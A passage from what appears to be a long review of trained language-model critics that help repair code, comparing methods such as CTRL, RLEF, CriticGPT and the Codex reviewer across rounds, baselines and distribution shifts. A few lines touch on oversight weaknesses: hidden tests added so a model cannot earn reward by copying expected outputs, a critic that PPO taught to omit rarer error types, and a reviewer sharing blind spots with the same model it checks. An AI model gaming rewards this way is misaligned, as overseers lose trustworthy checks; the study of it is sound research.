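They used the model for simulations with assumed values. A strong critic had $p_{cc} = 0.9$ and $p_{cw} = 0.3$, for a limit of 75%, and a weak one had 0.7 and 0.15, for a limit of 33%. The first-round results on CodeContests give estimates for the real critic. Before editing, 92.12% of programs were wrong and 7.88% were right. The editor repaired 4.73 percentage points of the wrong programs, so $p_{cw}$ is 0.051. It broke 0.85 points of the right ones, so $p_{cc}$ is 0.892. CTRL therefore protects right programs about as well as the simulated strong critic, but it repairs wrong ones only a third as often as the weak one.

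With these values, the limit is 32%, and the model predicts much larger gains than Xie and colleagues measured:

| Rounds | Measured pass@1 | Two-state model | Model with unfixable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.76% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 14.18% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 15.15% | 17.8% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 16.24% | 22.0% | 16.8% |

The two-state model assumes that every wrong program is equally likely to be repaired in every round. In practice, the first round repairs the programs that are easy to fix, so the ones that remain wrong are harder.

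The last column of the table allows for this by assuming that only 11% of the wrong programs can be repaired at all, that each round repairs 46% of those still left, and that regressions stay at 0.85%. The 11% and 46% come from the corrections after one and two rounds, so only the predictions for rounds three and five test these assumptions. Those predictions are about half a percentage point too high. The estimated limit is 17% instead of 32%. On this estimate, five rounds achieve nearly all the improvement this critic and editor can make on CodeContests.

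The two-state model also predicts too many regressions, 3.1% after five rounds against the measured 0.85%, because it leaves out the stopping rule. It predicts 17.2% corrections, almost twice the measured 9.21%, but the excess regressions partly offset this error in the net change in accuracy. The stopping rule may also explain a small part of the excess corrections, since a wrong program that the critic approves is not edited again.

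### Extra rounds or extra attempts

Five rounds give the editor five more chances to write a correct program. Some of the gain would appear even if the critiques were useless, so a fair test would compare the loop with the same number of independent attempts. Critics that run for the same number of rounds can still be compared with each other, but the gain alone doesn't show that the critiques caused it.

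Xie and colleagues compare their critic with other critics, but they don't compare the loop with independent attempts on the benchmarks. Their published averages aren't enough to tell which would solve more problems. After five rounds, the editor has written up to six programs per problem. Six independent attempts, each with a 7.88% average success rate, could solve as few as 8% of the problems if the same ones succeed every time, or as many as 47% if the successes never overlap. The loop also generates up to five critiques, and the compute they use could go toward more attempts instead.

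Independent attempts have a drawback too, because someone has to choose one of them. This is easy with tests, but without them the choice depends on a model's judgement. In the simulations of Xie and colleagues, 10% of independent programs are right, and a good judge approves 70% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Only 28% of the approved programs are then right (0.07 out of 0.25), however many the editor writes. A good critic can raise that share by making each new program more likely to be right. A useful baseline for CTRL would be to draw independent programs until its critic approves one, which would use the critic's verdict but not its advice.

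An early experiment, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), had models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write feedback on their own programs and repair them. It compared the results with independently generated programs, using the same total number of samples. Repair wasn't reliably better, and it was hard to predict when it would help. It worked better when the initial programs were more varied.

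*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing a failed program. Small code models had up to eight attempts per problem. In one condition they retried blind, without seeing their earlier work. In the others they saw their failed program with either real test feedback or a placebo. Success rates with real and placebo feedback differed by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these differences was significant. Compared with a blind retry, showing the failed program with placebo feedback lowered the success rate by 6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion. At 7 billion, adding written reflection raised the success rate by 0.8 points, which was not significant, and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

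Larger models seem to do better at repeated self-repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of self-repair with five independent programs on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat independent sampling for three of the four models, all but the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters. It also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. However, the repair runs always took the most likely next token, while the independent ones sampled at random, so feedback wasn't the only difference. Part of the reduction in tokens may also come from stopping as soon as a repair works, which independent sampling can do too if the model writes its programs one at a time. Blind retries did stop at the first success in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, and they used the fewest tokens at every model size.

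These experiments used a model's own feedback or test results, not a trained critic. They suggest that repeated rounds without a trained critic often gain little over plain retries, which is a reason both to train the critic and to include plain retries as a baseline.

### Why later rounds add less

The drop-off over rounds is common in untrained loops. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured it for 18 models on HumanEval, giving each model one initial attempt and five debugging attempts. They fitted the curve

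$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness here appears to mean the share of still-unsolved problems that an attempt solves, since this reading roughly reproduces several of the published final scores. A constant success rate on the remaining problems would then give λ = 0.

For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.46, so effectiveness halves every 1.5 attempts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it is 1.33, and effectiveness halves in about half an attempt. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. (The curve starts with the initial attempt, so part of this loss is the step from writing a program to debugging one.)

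The problems still unsolved after each attempt are harder, but the model may also get stuck on its first idea. To test this, Adnan and Kuhn deleted the conversation partway through and had the model start again from the problem statement, keeping the total at six attempts. If difficulty were the only obstacle, a fresh start shouldn't help. They tried two restart points for each of nine models, and the score rose in 16 of the 18 cases. Restarting at the earlier point added 4.0 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, from 72.6% to 82.3%.

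This is consistent with small models doing worse when they are shown their failed programs. If the CTRL critic helps mostly by getting the editor to abandon a bad approach, starting over on a schedule could achieve some of the same gain without a critic.

Repair tools differ widely in how many rounds they allow. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) mentions one that stops within three turns and another that allows ten. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, models had achieved 46% to 53% of the attainable gain by the second iteration, and by the seventh, further iterations added almost nothing. More rounds could help when each one brings new information. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), models repair software that fails to build after a move to another type of processor, and each attempt produces a new build log. GPT-5-mini's success rate improved by 13.5%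 over three iterations. The next error can appear in the log only after the model has fixed the previous one, whereas a second critique of a short function may add nothing new.

### Training the editor to use feedback

A loop can also fail because the editor uses feedback poorly. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained the code-writing model instead of a critic. The model writes a program, sees the results of a few public tests, and can revise the program twice. PPO trains the model with a reward of 1 if the final program passes every test, including hidden ones, and −1 if it doesn't. The hidden tests stop the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

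They also made the comparison with independent attempts. Each cell gives the share of CodeContests problems solved with one submission, after the model has written up to three programs:

| Model | Three independent programs | Three turns with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |
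| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, feedback hardly helped, and the models often submitted the same program again. After training, three turns with feedback beat three independent programs by 6.3 points for the small model and 9.8 points for the large one. With larger budgets, five turns per attempt worked best, and allowing ten did not help further.

Gehring and colleagues also replaced the real test results with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs, and the drop grew with the number of turns. So the trained models were using the content of the feedback, unlike the small models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. A critic could be tested the same way, by giving the editor critiques of a different program. If the editor did just as well with those, the explanations of the bugs would not be helping.

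Gehring and colleagues also compared PPO with rejection sampling. They collected the 70B model's multi-turn attempts on the training problems and fine-tuned it on the successful ones. This single round of rejection sampling left the score almost unchanged at 27.2%, while PPO reached 40.1%. The gap is 2.5 standard errors under the unpaired formula. As in Coffee-Gym, PPO's lead could come from fresh data instead of its loss. Still, the result suggests that learning to revise over several turns takes more than copying successful examples.

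Training on several turns also helped. Gehring and colleagues' 70B model, trained with PPO, solved 40.1% of the problems in three turns after multi-turn training, compared with 32.9% after training on single programs only. CTRL's critic has had only single-round training, and Xie and colleagues list multi-turn training as future work. It might also improve the critic's later rounds, although critiquing code is a different task from writing it.

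RLEF's value network predicts one value for each response instead of one for each token, which worked best in early experiments. Predicting one value per critique may also be useful for critics and would be a simple change to try on CTRL's unstable value network, although PPO could then no longer give a decisive word more credit than the others. Later, *MURPHY* (2025) trains code-writing models over several turns with a version of GRPO and reports gains of up to 6.2 points on HumanEval.

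### How much a well-informed critique could achieve

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *CONVCODEWORLD*, tested how much different kinds of feedback help over ten rounds. They used 1,140 Python problems and had GPT-4o write two kinds of critique. For novice critiques, it mostly put error messages and test results into words. For expert critiques, it could see the correct solution. The table shows the share of problems that each editor solved within ten rounds:

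| Editor | No feedback | Full test results | Test results and novice critiques | Expert critiques, no test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2% | 37.5% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 89.7% |

Ten rounds of test results raised GPT-4's score by 24.5 points but DeepSeek-Coder's by only 2.3. With expert critiques, DeepSeek-Coder gained 47.6 points. Weak editors apparently need an explanation of what a failed test means, so a trained critic should help them most.

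The expert scores are better read as an upper bound than as a target for a trained critic. Han and colleagues checked that the expert critiques did not leak the solution's code, but a critic that has seen the solution can still describe it in words. A trained critic has to find the bug without seeing the solution. Still, the gap between novice and expert critiques shows that much of the limit on this benchmark came from the feedback, so the loop doesn't have to stall after two or three rounds.

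The editor that solves problems in the fewest rounds may not solve the most problems. Han and colleagues also scored speed, giving a full point for a correct first program, half a point for a correct second one, and so on. With test results and expert critiques, GPT-4o had the best speed score but solved 86.2% of the problems within ten rounds, while GPT-4 solved 92.5%. Similarly, a ranking of critics after one round, such as the main Coffee-Gym comparison, might not hold after ten.

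Training an editor on one kind of feedback can also make it worse at using others. ReflectionCoder, a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on test results and novice-style critiques, solved 50.4% of the problems when given the same kind of feedback, slightly more than the original model. With expert critiques alone, it solved 79.1%, while the original solved 82.8%.

### Critics that go stale

In all of these loops, the provider of the feedback stays the same. That could become a problem if the model receiving the critiques keeps learning, because its mistakes change. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, call this critic staleness and propose training both models together. They use agent tasks rather than code: shopping in a simulated web store (WebShop), doing household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), carrying out simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering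 questions by searching (DeepSearch).

In their method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and receives a score. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the agent makes a new attempt after each one. GRPO then updates both models. The critic's reward for raising the score from $s_o$ to $s_r$ is

$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 receives a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 receives 0.05. This is meant to keep the critic looking for small faults once the agent is nearly perfect. But GRPO weakens this effect because the initial score is the same for all eight critiques and cancels out. The formula then affects only how much the differences between the new scores count.

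These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| With a critic that keeps learning | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

The frozen critic was worse than no critic on two of the four tasks. But it seems to have been the original model with no training as a critic, so the comparison mixes the effect of going stale with the effect of never having been trained. Training a critic for half the run and then freezing it would separate the two. The training curves are better evidence of staleness. On WebShop, the agent with the frozen critic did well early on, then improved more slowly and fell behind.

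To check whether the critiques improved during training, Li and colleagues had an outside model sort them by how specific they were. On WebShop, the share that pinpointed a precise error rose from 13% early in training to 42% late, while the share with only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%. The more specific critiques also helped the agent more, though they weren't necessarily more accurate. Early in training, trying again raised the average score by 6.5 points with a critique and 0.8 points without one. Late in training, the gains were 7.5 and 0.2 points.

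This compares the critic directly with plain retries, but it favours the critic in two ways. The critic is given the official score, which a blind retry doesn't use. The comparison also averages eight new attempts, whereas a user with a reliable test could take the best one. Training the critic alongside the agent took 11% to 25% longer than training the agent alone.

Even if its editor never changes, a code critic faces a milder version of this problem within a single loop. CTRL trained its critic only on first drafts. By the third round, the critic is reading programs that are still in the loop after two of its critiques, and these may contain the bugs it tends to miss. Adding such programs to the training data would be an easy way to test whether the critic or the difficulty of the remaining problems limits the later rounds.

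## Tests outside the training distribution

A program on its third revision differs only a little from the first drafts used to train a critic. Researchers have also tested trained critics on larger changes: another editor, an unfamiliar library or programming language, other kinds of bugs, and questions unrelated to code. Most of these tests used a single trained critic, so they can show whether its training carried over but not how PPO, DPO and rejection sampling rank.

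The one exception is the five-round test by Chae and colleagues, in which critics trained on human mistakes were tested on programs written by a model. PPO and DPO stayed ahead of rejection sampling there, but by margins that could be due to chance.

### Another model as the editor

The smallest change is to keep the problems and replace the editor. The Coffee-Gym critic earned its PPO rewards through a DeepSeek-Coder editor, so it might have learned phrasings that work only on that model. Chae and colleagues therefore also paired it with OpenCodeInterpreter and CodeGemma. Each cell gives pass@1 without critiques, with the PPO critic's critiques and with GPT-4-Turbo's critiques:

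| Editor | Coffee problems | HumanEvalFix |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33.8 / 47.2 / 44.4 | 60.4 / 73.8 / 74.4 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 30.5 / 42.7 / 43.3 | 65.8 / 70.1 / 72.5 |
| CodeGemma | 14.4 / 31.1 / 22.7 | 53.7 / 59.7 / 65.8 |

This version of OpenCodeInterpreter is a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, so CodeGemma is the better test of whether the critic helps a model from another family. It clearly does: with the PPO critic, CodeGemma repaired 30 more of the 180 Coffee programs, a gain of 3.9 standard errors under the unpaired formula. The five-round test paired the PPO, DPO and rejection-sampling critics with OpenCodeInterpreter but only the PPO critic with CodeGemma, so it is unknown whether PPO's lead would hold with a different model family. Some of CodeGemma's gain may also come from copying, since the PPO critic sometimes includes corrected code, which helps a weak editor most.

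The gains on HumanEvalFix were smaller with the new editors, ten functions for CodeGemma and seven for OpenCodeInterpreter, and neither is significant under the unpaired formula. The PPO critic beat GPT-4-Turbo on the Coffee problems with two of the three editors but trailed it on HumanEvalFix with all three. Most of these gaps are small, but the pattern fits a critic that learned most about the kind of problem it trained on, which may explain the smaller gains on HumanEvalFix.

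Xie and colleagues moved their GRPO critic, CTRL, further from its training setup by having GPT-4o write both the first drafts and the revisions. The critic therefore had to find faults in the work of a stronger model than the one it had trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the problems alone, 23.03% after one round with the critic and 25.45% after five. Five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left its score at 20.61%, and five rounds of critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder lowered it to 19.52%.

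The critic had a similar effect on each program whether GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder was the editor. In one round, GPT-4o repaired 6% of its wrong programs and broke 12% of its correct ones, while Qwen2.5-Coder repaired 5% and broke 11%. But GPT-4o started with more correct programs to break, so its net gain was smaller, at 2.4 points instead of 3.9.

The 4.84-point gain after five rounds amounts to 40 of 825 programs. The 825 programs cover only 165 problems, with five attempts at each, and the unpaired standard error is between 2.1 and 4.6 points, depending on how similar the attempts at each problem are.

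The results on the other two benchmarks are weaker. On MBPP+, five rounds raised GPT-4o's score from 77.67% to 77.94%, about five programs in 1,890. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 32.32% to 34.11% with the trained critic and to 35.54% with the untrained one. Xie and colleagues see the results as evidence that a weaker model can help supervise a stronger one. The CodeContests result supports this, but on LiveCodeBench the weaker model did at least as well before it was trained as a critic.

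Gandhi and colleagues trained a critic to advise whole agents, using attempts by two of them, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Their main test included Qwen3-Next-80B and five agents that were new to the critic. DPO added 2.0 points over SFT for Qwen3-Next-80B and an average of 2.6 points for the five new agents, so its benefit didn't depend on the critic having seen the agent before.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT critic on CWM-32B's attempts alone. It raised Qwen3-Next-80B's score by 3.6 points and Qwen3-32B's by 2.6. The version trained on both agents' attempts raised them by 5.2 and 5.0 points, but had about twice as much training data. More variety among the agents may help, but the larger gains could also come from the extra data.

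### An unfamiliar library

NumpyEval contains problems that require NumPy, a Python library for array calculations. Chae and colleagues had OpenCodeInterpreter write the programs and revise them using the PPO critic's critiques. Pass@1 was 70.3%, compared with 68.3% for the baseline. These scores correspond to solving 71 and 69 of the 101 problems, a gain of two problems.

The difference between the two runs has a standard error of 6.5 points under the unpaired formula. Even a paired comparison would be of little use, because if the runs differed on only two problems, both problems would favour the PPO critic one time in four by chance.

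The baseline also makes the gain hard to interpret. The paper's table lists the 68.3% under the editor's name alone, but the text describes it as the score with self-feedback. Compared with no critique, self-feedback lowered this model's score by 3.7 points on HumanEvalFix and by 9.4 points on the Coffee problems. If it lowered the NumpyEval score by a similar amount, the editor might have scored above 70.3% without any critic.

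Chae and colleagues conclude from NumpyEval that their critic is not overfitted to the Coffee dataset. The result makes a severe drop in performance on NumPy problems unlikely, and their examples show the critic giving sensible advice when the problem is stated in code comments instead of ordinary prose. But a 95% interval for the gain runs from about −11 to +15 points, so the critic could help or harm. They did not test a DPO or rejection-sampling critic on NumpyEval, so the result doesn't help in choosing between the methods.

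### Other programming languages

Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics only on Python projects, then tested the 8-billion-parameter SFT critic on 300 issues from Multi-SWE-Bench, which collects real issues from projects in other languages. Qwen3-Next-80B went from 9.7% to 11.7% of issues resolved, and Qwen3-32B from 1.3% to 3.3%. Both gains are 2.0 points, or six issues. (The paper's introduction gives gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages, while the analysis speaks of nine languages. The figures here follow the results table.)

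Six extra issues are a significant gain only if the agent still resolved every issue with the critic that it had resolved alone. The same critic had added 5.2 and 5.0 points on Python issues. The gains in points are much smaller on the multilingual benchmark, but the agents also score much lower on it without a critic. Relative to its score without a critic, Qwen3-Next-80B gained 26% on Python and 21% on the other languages.

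This critic mostly comments on how an agent is working, and problems such as repeating a failed command look much the same in a Java project as in a Python one. A critic that has to find bugs, such as a loop that skips the first element, may depend more on the language. Chae and colleagues used only Python and list this as a limitation.

HumanEvalFix contains 164 faulty functions, each in six languages, for 984 in all. The Coffee-Gym experiments used only the Python versions. Running all five critics on the other 820 would show whether PPO's lead carries over to new languages. The larger sample would also make the comparison more precise, though less so than 820 separate problems would, because it repeats the same 164 problems in five languages.

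Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer related evidence from a model that writes code in *CRITIQUE-CODER*. They trained Qwen3 models on Python problems with GRPO, but turned 20% of the problems into a reviewing task. In this task, the model reads another model's program, writes a critique and gives a verdict, and it is rewarded only if the verdict is right. The comparison model was trained with ordinary GRPO on the same problems and wrote programs for all of them.

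On Aider-Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.4% before training, 34.5% after ordinary GRPO and 35.6% with the reviewing task added. Learning to write Python therefore helped a good deal with other languages. The reviewing task added only about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

### Bugs that nobody planted

CriticGPT, OpenAI's PPO-trained critic, was trained mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on ChatGPT's own mistakes, using answers that a human rater had scored low and given a clear reason for the score. These natural bugs were less severe on average than the inserted ones, and people found them more easily.

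On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 62.8% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 67%. The human critiques were probably better on natural bugs, which people find more easily, and this may explain some of the drop.

ChatGPT is a better baseline, since it had no special training on inserted bugs. Compared with ChatGPT, the critic trained with PPO alone did relatively worse on natural bugs than on inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This is probably because raters had a particular inserted bug to refer to when they judged most training critiques, so comments on other types of error seldom earned much reward.

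The critic retained some ability to write such comments. Adding the reward-model search described earlier improved its performance on both kinds of bugs. PPO seems to have had more effect on which faults the critic mentioned than on which ones it could recognise. A team could therefore recover some breadth by running the search when it uses the critic, but it would also get more false alarms.

Competition problems were harder. Contractors saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic, one per solution, did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect an imbalance in effort, since ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw in the wrong solution. Coffee-Gym and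 CTRL report gains on competition problems, but both trained their critics on such problems and gave the critiques to an editor instead of a person choosing between two programs.

### Questions that are not about code

JudgeBench contains pairs of GPT-4o answers, one right and one wrong, to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Xie and colleagues had the CTRL critic write several critiques of each answer, then chose the answer it rated correct more often.

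The critic chose correctly in 64.3% of the 350 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the result is well above chance. Xie and colleagues describe the critic as competitive overall with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better on the coding questions. They give the breakdown by category only in a chart.

A capable model can often tell a right answer from a wrong one without this training, so the score doesn't measure how much the training contributed. SFT may also have contributed more than GRPO, since nearly all of the gain in the average F1 of the critic's verdicts on CodeContests came from SFT.

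Comparing two answers also hides excessive harshness, because a critic that is too harsh on everything can still rank the better answer first. A user with only one answer would get a false alarm from that critic. JudgeBench tests only the critic's verdict, not its advice, because no editor acted on these critiques.

McAleese and colleagues ran the PPO critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, second annotators who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

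By the paper's count, the critic found hundreds of real problems far from its training. But the 24% and the 6% can't be compared directly, because the 24% covers only the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% covers all answers rated flawless. A fair comparison depends on the share of answers the critic flagged, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose the critic flags 250 of 1,000 such answers. Contractors would confirm 60 problems, as many as unaided annotators would report after reading all 1,000. The critic would have saved them 750 readings without finding any more problems. If it flagged all 1,000 answers, contractors would confirm 240 problems.

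The contractors in the first group had also read an argument that the answer was wrong. A critique can help them notice a fault they would have missed, but it can also lead them to give a lower rating if it is persuasive and false. A fairer test would give the flagged answers to two groups, one with the critiques and one without, and have experts settle the disagreements.

The reward model also generalized to these tasks. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model had scored highly, contractors confirmed more problems and saw fewer invented ones.

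Ruan and colleagues tested whether practice at judging programs helps with logic puzzles. They used four tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests:

| Task | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with the reviewing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time arithmetic | 40.5 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 43.3 | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| Zebra puzzles | 36.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Board game rules | 66.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
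| Average | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

The reviewing task raised the average score across the four tasks by 4.0 points. The scores are consistent with 200 questions for each of three tasks and 120 for the pronoun task, so the gain would be about 28 questions out of 720, or 1.5 standard errors under the unpaired formula. The improvement on all four tasks is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run of the 4-billion-parameter model.

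Even if the gain is real, it is a gain in solving problems, and the same model did poorly at critiquing its own solutions. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, critique each one 64 times, and submit the program with the most favourable verdicts, but this did not improve its score. They suggest that the training helps the model reason more carefully before it answers, but does not give it a reliable way to judge an answer without the reasoning behind it.

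The training labels may have contributed. A program counted as correct if it passed at least 80% of its tests, a threshold meant to allow for slow programs that ran out of time. This rule would also have rewarded the model for approving some programs with real bugs.

### Reviewers in daily use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It checks every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) inside OpenAI, and in October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 a day from outside. CriticGPT influenced its methods but was suited to simpler tasks. CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation, whereas the Codex reviewer can search the whole project and run code. With the same access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and further training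 as a reviewer improved it again. The post doesn't name the training method.

The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. A comment is worth showing if

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

is positive. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Showing the comment pays off only if it is at least 37.5% likely to be right.

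Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. These figures show that developers find the reviewer useful, but they don't measure its accuracy. An author may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment, or postpone acting on a correct one. The people who react to comments may also not be typical.

Even experienced developers can misjudge a review comment. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of investigating that they were correct. She also warns that people have started to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

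Trębacz and colleagues report fewer bug fixes after merging, which would be stronger evidence than reactions, but they give no figure and no comparison group. A study could create a comparison group by hiding the comments on a random share of low-risk pull requests, then count later bug fixes in both groups.

The reviewer seems to do less well on code written by Codex. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. This may be because authors care less about code they didn't write. But in a test on problems that people had already confirmed, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in human-written code. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems. As models write more code, this could matter more than a change of library or language.

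### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning under a shift

The critic experiments give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning transfers better than fine-tuning. CTRL's SFT critic has a published revision score only on CodeContests, with the editor model used in training, so it is unknown whether GRPO's lead over SFT grew or shrank on other benchmarks or with other editors. Gandhi and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on agents not seen in training, and DPO kept its small advantage, but they trained DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. CriticGPT is in one respect evidence against the idea, because PPO made it overlook kinds of bugs that were rare in training.

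The closest test, described earlier, used models that repair code without a critic. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained with rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning each repaired about 78% of programs with unfamiliar types of bugs.

The table lists the main transfer results, ordered roughly by how far each test is from the training data. Gains are relative to the same system without the critic unless the table gives another comparison.

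| Shift | Critic and training method | Result | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New editor, CodeGemma | Chae and colleagues, PPO | 14.4% to 31.1% | 180 programs |
| New editor, OpenCodeInterpreter | Chae and colleagues, PPO | 30.5% to 42.7% | 180 programs |
| Stronger editor, GPT-4o | Xie and colleagues, GRPO | CodeContests: 20.61% to 25.45% in five rounds | 165 problems, five attempts each |
| Five new agents | Gandhi and colleagues, DPO | 2.6 points over SFT on average | 500 issues per agent |
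| New library, NumPy | Chae and colleagues, PPO | 68.3% (self-feedback) to 70.3% | 101 problems, inferred from the scores |
| New programming languages | Gandhi and colleagues, SFT | 2.0 points for each of two agents | 300 issues |
| Natural instead of inserted bugs | McAleese and colleagues, PPO with search | Preferred to human critiques in 62.8% of comparisons | About 440 comparisons, inferred from the interval |
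| General questions, JudgeBench | Xie and colleagues, GRPO | 64.3% correct, against 50% for guessing | 350 pairs |
| Answers rated flawless | McAleese and colleagues, PPO | Problem confirmed in 24% of flagged answers | Not reported |
| Logic puzzles | Ruan and colleagues, code writer trained with GRPO on verdicts | 48.8% (ordinary GRPO) to 52.8% | 720 questions, inferred from the scores |
| Daily use at OpenAI | Trębacz and colleagues, method not named | Code changed after 52.7% of comments | Not reported |
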